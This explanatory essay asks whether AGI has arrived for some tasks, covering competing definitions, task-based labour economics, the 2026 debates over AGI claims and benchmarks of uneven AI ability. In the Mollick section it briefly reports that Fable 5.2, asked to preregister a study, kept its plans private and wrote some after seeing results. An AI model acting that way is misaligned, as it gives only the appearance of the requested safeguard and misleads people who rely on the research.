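# Is strong AI already here for some tasks? How AI's ability is measured task by task

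## What would it mean for strong AI to be here already, but only for some tasks?

Strong AI, as most people in the field now use the phrase, is artificial intelligence that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. By 2026, AI systems had become good enough at parts of that work for OpenAI to hint at success. When it released its Astra model on September 3, the company said that general AI had perhaps arrived or was about to, Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Others answer that a system with large gaps in its abilities is not strong AI. A middle position is that strong AI is already here, but only for some tasks.

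Taken literally, the claim that strong AI is here for only some tasks is close to a contradiction, since breadth is part of what "strong" means. People who say it usually mean something sensible, but they could mean any of at least four things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other three.

### Strong AI, AGI and transformative AI

The phrase "strong AI" has an older, philosophical meaning. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He called the more modest view, that computers are useful tools for studying minds, "weak AI." Searle imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols, and producing answers that looked exactly like a native speaker's. He would still understand no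 Chinese. Because Searle assumed that the answers were excellent, no measurement of AI's work could settle his question about understanding. The work can also be judged without settling that question, just as a lease is sound or unsound whether or not its drafter understood it. Below, "strong AI" means broad human-level ability.

Strong AI is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. People still define AGI differently. Any definition has to specify which tasks count and which humans set the standard.

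Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, separated how well a system performs from how widely it performs. On their scale, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out, the general AI systems of about 2024 reached only the "Emerging" level. Above it come "Competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "Expert" (the 90th), "Virtuoso" (the 99th) and "Superhuman". The Go-playing program AlphaGo is a virtuoso on this scale, but a narrow one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, instead took tests that psychologists use on people and asked for the abilities of a well-educated adult. Two more definitions, from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and from OpenAI, appear in a comparison by Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*

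| Source of the standard | Tasks that count | Humans who set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks | The median skilled adult |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten groups of mental abilities, such as reasoning and memory | A well-educated adult |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten mental faculties, including attention and social cognition | A representative sample of adults with at least upper secondary schooling |
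| Hinton | Nearly all cognitive things that humans do | Humans, not further specified |
| OpenAI | Most economically valuable work | Humans, not further specified |

The last column matters a great deal. The median adult with a secondary education cannot draft a commercial lease, so a system could beat that person on all ten faculties and still be no use to a law firm. Todd points out that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not random people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the yardstick at all, because human cognition is itself not general, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. That may be a fair point about intelligence, but the human yardstick still seems right for a question about paid work, because a human is the alternative an employer has.

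Transformative AI is a term about consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed version with three ways to qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
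- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages as of 2016;
- a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself.

The comparison with history is still imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from clear what would count as change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal have since proposed a numerical threshold. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that they require growth in total factor productivity (the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain)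 of at least three to five times the historical rate.

A system could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky's example is AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments well enough to speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did. It could do this while being very bad at most other jobs.

A system could also be AGI without being transformative. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by abilities that well-educated people commonly have, leave out specialist know-how, and warn that their score does not directly predict automation. Suppose a system earned full marks but cost $200 an hour to run. It would be AGI by their definition, but hardly any employer would use it to replace a clerk who earns $40 an hour. Karnofsky thought that anything general enough to count as AGI would probably be transformative too. He may well be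 right, but his prediction depends on costs and uptake, and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

### Four claims that sound like one

Somebody who says that strong AI is here for some tasks could mean any of these:

- (a) on some tasks, AI's work is as good as an expert's;
- (b) such tasks are a large share of paid knowledge work;
- (c) one general system does them, as opposed to a drawerful of special tools;
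- (d) where people use AI for them, the effects on output and jobs are already large.

Expert quality on some tasks is by far the easiest thing to establish, but it implies very little on its own. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. AlphaGo plays Go at a level almost no human reaches, but very few people play Go for a living.

The same gap can exist in ordinary office work. Suppose AI drafts legal documents as well as an expert lawyer does, and drafting takes a tenth of lawyers' hours (the figures here are invented). Claim (a) is then true, but only for a tenth of legal work, which is itself only part of knowledge work, so (b) does not follow. Even if drafting took no time, a lawyer could do at most 1/0.9 times as much work, a gain of about 11%. That would help the firm but hardly transform it, so (d) is false even among the lawyers who use the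 system. If one lawyer in five uses it, the gain across the profession is about 2%, which would be hard to detect in the statistics.

Claim (c) matters for a different reason. A hundred narrow programs could together cover much of office work and change the economy without any of them being general. Todd argues that AI narrower than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, while AI that can do almost everything a person can would be more like an addition to the workforce.

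Researchers disagree, though, about what counts as one system. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole product, including whatever tools its makers have built in, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter. When a model relies on a search tool to make up for unreliable recall, they call this a "capability contortion", a workaround that gives a brittle illusion of generality. Testing the whole product is surely right for deciding whether AI drafts good leases, but the stricter view is more convincing for deciding whether it is AGI, since a workaround that serves for one task may fail on the next.

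Generality doesn't produce economic effects by itself either. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* points out that a general-purpose technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions before it changes society at large.

### Why economists count tasks and not jobs

All four claims are about tasks, while most people talk about work in terms of jobs. The habit of splitting jobs into tasks owes a great deal to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003), which examined why demand for educated workers had risen as computers spread. Autor, Levy and Murnane treated work as a series of tasks and asked which of them a computer could perform. A task was "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, like adding up a ledger or moving a windshield into place on an assembly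 line. It was "nonroutine" if nobody understood the procedure well enough to write it down. Nonroutine tasks included driving through city traffic, reading the handwriting on a personal check, solving novel problems and forming persuasive arguments.

Their model fits in a line:

$$Q=(L_R+C)^{1-\beta}\,L_N^{\beta}$$

Here $Q$ is output, $L_R$ and $L_N$ are routine and nonroutine labour, $C$ is computer capital, and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The formula adds computers to routine labour, so a computer can replace a routine worker. Nonroutine labour multiplies the result, so an extra hour of it is worth $\beta\,((L_R+C)/L_N)^{1-\beta}$, which rises as firms install more computers. With $\beta$ at one half, four times as much routine input doubles both output and the value of each nonroutine hour. A computer can therefore replace labour in one part of a job while raising the value of another.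 In the paper's example, better searches of the legal literature improve a lawyer's research.

Using American data for 1960 to 1998, the three economists found that work had shifted from routine to nonroutine tasks since the 1970s, as their model predicted. They estimated that this shift explained 60% of the growth in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes within occupations whose names had stayed the same, so a count of job titles would have missed it. They also warned against assuming that a machine must copy everything a worker does before it can take over the work. Cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, even though they couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

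The line between routine and nonroutine tasks has held up less well than the method. It assumed that computers need explicit instructions, but today's AI systems learn from examples, so they can attempt tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, also criticize assessing tasks one at a time. An AI agent that takes a goal, plans the steps and returns a finished memorandum also decides what to research first and when to go to the partner. The need for someone to make those decisions is the usual reason for thinking a paralegal is safe even if AI can do most of the listed tasks. This is a good reason to test whole assignments as well as single tasks. It does not show that paralegals are losing their jobs, and the paper's displacement figures are projections from assumed rates of adoption.

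Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, define a task as economists do, as a unit of work activity that produces output. A skill, by contrast, is something a worker has. Researchers mostly take their lists of tasks from O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has data on 923 occupations, according to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, and its *Task Statements* file contains 18,796 entries, each belonging to exactly one occupation. According to the Department of Labor, the data come from continuing surveys of workers in each occupation, supplemented in some cases by occupation experts.

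The careers page *Lawyers* reproduces a list of 22 tasks that lawyers do. Fifteen are "core", meaning that they score at least 67% for relevance and at least 3.0 for importance. These include advising clients, analyzing the probable outcomes of cases, negotiating settlements, supervising legal assistants and representing clients in court. The other seven are "supplemental" and include selecting jurors and questioning witnesses.

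The list is useful but coarse. A single entry covers preparing, drafting and reviewing "wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases, and contracts", so a system that writes good leases but terrible patent applications has no clear score on that entry. The file of task statements also doesn't record how much time lawyers spend on each task. If AI mastered two of the 22 tasks, or 9% of the entries, those two could take up almost any share of a lawyer's week.

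### Five things to measure about a task

For an entry such as drafting a lease, researchers can try to find out five things:

1. whether AI could in principle speed the task up substantially at equal quality, which economists call exposure;
2. how good AI's work is in a test;
3. whether AI finishes the task unaided, and does so reliably;
4. whether people use AI for it;
5. whether anything changes in output or employment.

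Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't mean the answer to the next is yes. For example, if a lawyer can fix an AI's mediocre draft in less time than it would take to write one, AI has sped up the task, so the task counts as exposed even though the AI's work falls short of expert quality.

Doing a task well in a test also doesn't show that an AI system can do it reliably on its own. A test provides clear instructions, while in a real assignment a client may forget to mention that there is a subtenant. Burnell and colleagues note that repeated runs of the same task can give wildly different results, especially when the task has many steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time. The researchers propose a set of cognitive tests themselves, but they insist that such tests cannot replace trials of a system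 in the actual workflow where someone plans to use it.

AI that can do a task reliably may still go unused. Gupta and Kumar score each task by multiplying three factors: AI's capability, how much of the task it can complete inside the normal workflow without a human stepping in, and how far employers have adopted it. They cut the workflow factor by 30% for tasks that carry legal accountability. A task with a capability of 0.9, a workflow factor of 0.7 and adoption of 0.5 would score only about 0.32. The inputs are rough (the tasks that get the cut are chosen by keyword), but keeping the factors apart is sensible, because you can infer little about the others from a high value for one.

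AI can be widely used and still leave output and employment much as they were. A lawyer who uses it to finish a lease by noon may then wait a week for the landlord's reply. On a larger scale, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption limit the speed of innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence, and that managers are slow to redesign work around a new supply of talent.

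Heavy use is also poor evidence of quality, because people may use AI for tasks it does badly. And a real effect can be missing from economic figures. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who argue that GDP, built for an industrial economy, misses free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. If clients get better leases for the same fee, the national accounts may not record the improvement.

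## Who says AGI has arrived, and do their arguments hold?

In 2023, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* argued that the best AI models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Those models still made mistakes in simple arithmetic. The paper was written by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig base their case on generality. IBM's Deep Blue could only play chess, but the language models of 2023 could discuss any topic that people had written about online, work in dozens of languages and attempt tasks they hadn't been trained for, given a one-sentence description or a few examples. They found this last ability especially important because it extends a system's range beyond the tasks its designers foresaw to any task a user can describe. They compared the models to ENIAC, built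 in 1945, which was slower and less reliable than later machines but was the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Morris and colleagues, who devised the "Levels of AGI" scale, reply that breadth has to come with performance, so it isn't enough for a model to write code or do mathematics if it isn't reliably correct. That seems right, at least for 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that the models of the time invented court cases, and a law firm can't rely on a system that makes up precedents, even if it can attempt any brief.

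### The argument in *Nature*

By February 2026 performance had improved a great deal, and four academics made the case again with much better evidence: Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. Going by Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, and by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on a news site for philosophers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

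1. General intelligence is the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, across many fields and with real strength in each.
2. We credit other people with it because of what they say and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
3. Current language models converse convincingly, perform at gold-medal level in olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields. We ask less than that of any individual person.
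4. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behaviour, so the models have it.

Much of the article argues against requirements for AGI that no person could meet. Nobody knows everything or has every skill, so AGI can't require either. People confidently assert false memories, so making things up doesn't disqualify a model. Needing far more examples than a child does doesn't disqualify it either, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year.

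The argument relies mostly on the comparison with individuals, which is weaker than it looks. Every person lacks most specialist skills, just as a lawyer may know no physics, so a general intelligence may lack them too. But the comparison doesn't show that a general intelligence may lack abilities that nearly every adult has. If a lawyer couldn't remember last month's clients, being good at physics wouldn't make up for it. Critics of the AGI claim mostly point to gaps of this kind.

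Chen and colleagues dismiss the idea that intelligence requires a body as bias in favour of humans, since Stephen Hawking's physical limits did not diminish his intelligence. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that their own definition takes humans as its standard, and that people do a lot of thinking with their hands and eyes. Chen and colleagues could answer by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, but that would narrow their claim.

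Will Conner's objection is harder to answer with a definition. Conner finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals when its situation changes and pursue them adaptively. Chen and colleagues reply that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a source of accurate answers that speaks only when asked, would still be intelligent. Perhaps it would, but an oracle is a poor model of an employee, since much of a lawyer's value, for example, lies in noticing problems the client never asked about.

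In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus dispute the evidence that AGI has arrived. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models. The three argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmarks (standard tests for AI) are weak evidence of this because developers train their models for the tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had conceded a similar point, that a person who passes a bar exam can usually handle related legal work, but a model tuned to the exam may not.

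Their best example is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm verdicts even if the input flagged the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues take this to show that similar behaviour can come from different processes. But the difference was visible in how confident the answers were, so a behavioural test that measures confidence can detect it. The experiment is evidence against the claim that those models judged as well as people did, but it doesn't show that looking at outputs is the wrong method.

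They also cite low estimates of AI's effect on productivity, but those bear on whether AI is transformative, not on whether it is general.

### Could a machine do everything and still not be intelligent?

Other critics would not be persuaded by any test result. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Feser (2026) argues that defining intelligence as the ability to do cognitive tasks is circular if "cognitive" tasks are those that require intelligence. He also considers the definition too broad, like defining gold as a yellow metal, which would include pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Skill at mathematics or language follows from that capacity, but a machine might imitate the skill without having the capacity.

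Feser then rejects the inference to the best explanation. We know that Penn and Teller use sleight of hand, so nobody weighs the hypothesis that they are only simulating magic against the hypothesis that their magic is real. Likewise, Feser says, computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so better programs can only produce better simulations.

The complaint about circularity is fair. Someone could repair the definition by listing the tasks, but it would then define an ability rather than intelligence. The comparison with magic is weaker when the task is to produce something. A conjuror only appears to saw an assistant in half, but a machine that "simulates" drafting a valid lease has produced a valid lease.

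In his version of the argument, also on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin imagines a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible input. The table could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. So how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and it isn't bias to draw a conclusion about a person that you wouldn't draw about a machine from the same answers. This is a good objection to defining intelligence as behaviour. It is weaker against treating behaviour only as evidence of intelligence, because no real system could store replies to everything, and success on new problems suggests that a system isn't just retrieving stored replies.

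In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) goes further and says that the known mechanism, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, already sufficiently explains what models do. That seems too quick. Neurons fire during every human thought, but knowing this explains very few thoughts. Leon Bergen, one of the original article's four authors, says in Johnson's account that researchers lack a detailed explanation of how the models' abilities emerged.

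Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the disagreement to functionalism, a theory of mind that has shaped thinking about AI since Turing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already answered critics who reject functionalism. They call a criticism "prescriptive" if it requires a system to be built a certain way as well as pass the test. They think passing should be enough, and that anyone who disagrees should improve the test. Feser would answer that no test of output could be good enough, in which case measurement can't settle the disagreement.

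### Two executives and no test

In spring 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told an interviewer that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived, R&D World reported. He expected AGI within a couple of years. It would still be better at some tasks than others, he said, but it could manage almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI was already here. According to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman had offered Huang an unusual test: whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang was willing to count an app that went viral briefly and then died as passing. He put the chance of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

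Those standards were loose, but other claims that AGI has arrived came with none. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September, Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." After the release, Huang wrote "AGI has arrived". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. Marcus made the same complaint within hours and called Huang's post "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

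Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trains its models, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang promised more of them along with the announcement. His commercial interest doesn't make the claim false, but without a test, readers have nothing else to judge it by. Brockman's standard from the spring, a floor of ability under almost every task, is more useful. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Those scores need to be compared with human scores before they can settle the question, but they don't look like such a floor.

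TechSpot reports that on an earnings call for the quarter ending in August 2026, Huang also called the AGI milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. This more modest claim is much easier to defend, provided that "AGI" here means expert work on those tasks rather than general ability.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, defined AGI in his newsletter One Useful Thing as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. This leaves out physical work, dealing with people and, as Mollick says, most actual jobs. He then tried to test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 against this definition. His verdict was "almost", or what he calls jagged AGI, meaning that it is expert in most areas but well behind people in some that matter.

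The successes are impressive. From one prompt, Fable turned a small USB keyboard into a games console. Mollick could find no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of two apps that control the device, worked out how to set the lights and read the joystick, and wrote six games that ran on the first try. This is hard to explain as retrieval of a stored answer.

Asked to launch a business, Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales staff about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced the plan, and Fable estimated that the business had a 20–40% chance of success. But Mollick stopped the trial before the business opened, so the trial shows that the model can plan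 a company but not whether it can run one.

Fable failed when the task called for taste. In 1941 the poet W. H. Auden taught a famously punishing literature course, and Mollick asked Fable for a fun version. Its first attempt was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website with tests. Its next was a children's game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident accounts of why a poem's rhythm mattered that ignored what Auden had said about the poem. Fable fixed each problem in minutes but detected none of them itself. Mollick wonders whether he was partly to blame for not saying what he wanted.

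Fable also wrote an original research paper, which found that company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick judged the draft better than he would expect from second-year PhD students, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked Fable to preregister the study, which means committing publicly to hypotheses and methods in advance. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. This was worse than a lapse of taste, because preregistration is meant to stop researchers from fitting their plans to the data.

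One man chose the tasks and judged the results, and no human experts did the same work for comparison. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not repeat it because he could not afford more than a few minutes of Fable. The trials are still good evidence that one general system can produce work that looks expert in several unrelated fields, but weaker evidence that it can do so without an expert to reject the first draft.

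### Tasks on which AI falls below most people

Todd says that AGI is not here. He compares AI with skilled specialists and lists things that the models of early 2026 did worse than almost all humans or, for research, worse than experts. Some of the list is already out of date. Mollick's September essay *The Overhang*, published in One Useful Thing, and the AGI Society's figures for Astra allow a rough update.

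| Todd's weak spot, early 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom | Partly overtaken. Mollick reports weeks' worth of human work from Astra and Fable 5.1 when a person guides them, but that is not the same as managing other people for weeks |
| Simple web navigation; piloting a drone | Astra ran a video generator through Mollick's browser. No news on drones |
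| Dealing with scammers, for example while managing a vending machine | Neither source covers it |
| Learning from experience beyond about a week; knowing how confident to be | Mixed. Fable 5.1 marked each book in a reconstructed library as certain, guess or unknown, but Fable 5.2 was overconfident about poems |
| Playing Pokémon as well as a child | Probably overtaken. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar interactive environments |
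| Novel research | Probably overtaken in mathematics. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, from an internal model stronger than Astra. Independent experts had yet to check it |

If that proof is correct, it also counts against the argument of Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who discounted earlier AI proofs as quick recombinations of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems.

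The remaining gaps are fewer, and mostly in things that unfold over time or involve other people. Todd considers the reply that AI already has the raw intelligence and lacks only the right software around it. He thinks some of the gaps are in raw skill, and adds that if nobody has built the software yet, nobody has built AGI yet either. That second point is hard to dispute. He also has a practical reason not to use the word yet. If people hear that AGI has arrived and see life going on much as before, they may conclude that it was never a big deal, and be unprepared for a system that can do almost everything.

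### Turning the dispute into a measurement

The "Levels of AGI" scale rates a system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a system may be superhuman at some tasks and still rate lower overall. Systems are compared with people who have the skill being tested, such as literate, fluent speakers for English writing. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading models competent at short essays and simple coding but only "Emerging" at most other tasks. Todd reports that the 2025 update left the overall rating unchanged.

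This scale is less strict than Todd because it requires success on only "most" tasks, so an AI could still earn the rating if it did worse than a child on a handful of them. But Morris and colleagues also say that a general AI must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for clarification or help. Fable's failure to notice its own mistakes in the Auden project therefore matters more than a weakness in chess would. The scale is hard to apply because it needs an agreed set of tasks, and Morris and colleagues say that no such benchmark has been built yet.

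Hendrycks and colleagues did specify what to count. They average scores for ten mental abilities, with 100% as the human level, and GPT-5 got 57%. According to Todd, GPT-5 came near the human level on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but was far below it on speed, memory, vision and hearing. If it scored 95% on each of the first three, the other seven must have averaged about 41%.

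An average can hide a missing ability almost completely. Take a system with 100% on nine abilities and 1% on memory. Its mean is

$$\frac{9\times 100+1}{10}=90.1\%,$$

about the same as for a system with 90% on everything. Yet the first would be useless for any job that requires remembering last week, while the second might be a decent colleague. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give about 63% to the first and 90% to the second. Reporting the lowest score would separate them further still. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the assumption behind talk of rising "levels" of intelligence, that all intelligences can be put in a single order. Any single percentage encourages it.

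The 57% is also a score for a 2025 model, so it is weak evidence about Astra or Fable 5.2. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with extra software around it would score higher, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably not count some of that gain, since they regard such software as a way around a missing ability.

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. It concluded that the field has no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Some of the proposed tests require a robot, including the Wozniak Coffee Test, which Morris and colleagues liken to cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The comparison lists evidence only from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain.

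Astra's best result was on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent must work out the goal and the rules without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test requires something close to the flexibility in new situations that Marcus says AGI should mean, so the result is evidence that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

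The AGI Society also argues that the best results of several systems can look impressive when added together, but nobody can use one system that does it all. For example, the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model than Astra, which OpenAI used only to formalize and verify the proof.

Marcus prefers a bet, for which he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks. They would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester, a consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, since he also helped to develop the ten-ability definition, and says several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is partly fair, because an ordinary educated adult could not do eight of the ten expert-level tasks, so failing them would not show that a machine is less capable than a person.

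### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and answers the article's question yes in one sense and no in another. Much of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Chen and colleagues could agree with Todd about every test score and still disagree about AGI, because they compare AI with an individual person and he compares it with a specialist in each field. Whether AGI needs a body, and whether it must do "most" tasks or "almost all", are also questions of definition. Feser's disagreement with Chen and colleagues goes deeper than the definition, but no new model will resolve it.

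Other disagreements are about facts. Marcus and his co-authors expect systems that excel on tests to fail in settings that differ only modestly from those tests. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect general models to handle tasks their designers never imagined. These predictions conflict when applied to the same model and kind of work, and researchers can test them by giving the model tasks it wasn't trained on. They can also test whether its confidence matches its accuracy and whether it can keep a project going for months without human correction. Mollick's business would have been a small test of that last ability, but he didn't let it open.

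## How uneven is AI's ability, and how is the unevenness measured?

The strongest result achieved with AI so far is probably a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so Claude did not find the proof on its own.

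*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), tested a skill closer to everyday research: deciding which experiment to run. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. That is a demanding comparison, though all eight problems came from one field.

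### What AI still does badly

Reading an analog clock is the usual example of a task AI does badly. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compares two results. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, the top model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. In the first ClockBench results, the best model scored only 13.3%, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

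By autumn the contrast was less clear. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) built a system that draws clocks at a requested time, and checked its pictures with three AI readers: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and ItsAboutTime, a small program that only reads clocks. On 960 pictures with times that were not multiples of five minutes, ItsAboutTime judged both hands to be within 6° of the requested position in 77.6%, GPT-5.6 in 50.7% and Claude Opus 5 in 46.7%. A misreading would rarely match the requested time, so the highest figure is probably nearest the truth. If so, GPT-5.6 misread at least a third of the correct clocks, though some of these mistakes may have been small, since 6° is only one minute for the minute hand. At quarter hours, GPT-5.6's figure was much closer to ItsAboutTime's, at 71.8% against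 77.7%.

Newer models seem to do better when the standard is looser. In *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reported where each clock hand pointed, with a tolerance of five minutes for the minute hand. They put 96% of the dials in the same class, such as "correct" or "10:10". Two models that couldn't read clocks would be unlikely to agree so often, although agreement doesn't prove accuracy and many of the dials did show 10:10. The old claim that AI can't tell the time is probably out of date, but the readings may still be too rough for a pressure gauge.

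Some image generators fail to draw clocks showing the requested time, but the best ones can do it. Cazzaniga asked 20 current image generators for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures. In 21%, all three showed 10:10, the time usually shown in watch advertisements. GPT 2.5 Flare and GPT 2.5 Sunburst drew every requested time correctly, while three other models set every clock to 10:10.

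Two other weaknesses matter more for work. Stanford HAI reported in the spring that robots succeeded at only 12% of real household tasks. Language models also still often guess instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer rather than none. This "hallucination rate" was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, down from 92% for its predecessor.

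### The experiment behind the "jagged frontier"

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some instruction in how to prompt it.

Some of the consultants worked on 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing new products and writing marketing copy. The researchers expected GPT-4 to be good at these tasks. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders scored more than 40% higher. Those who had scored below average beforehand improved on their earlier scores by 43%, and those who had scored above average improved by 17%.

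The others had to advise a company on which of its brands to back, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this case to lie outside GPT-4's ability. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but details in the notes changed the answer. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, and those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to.

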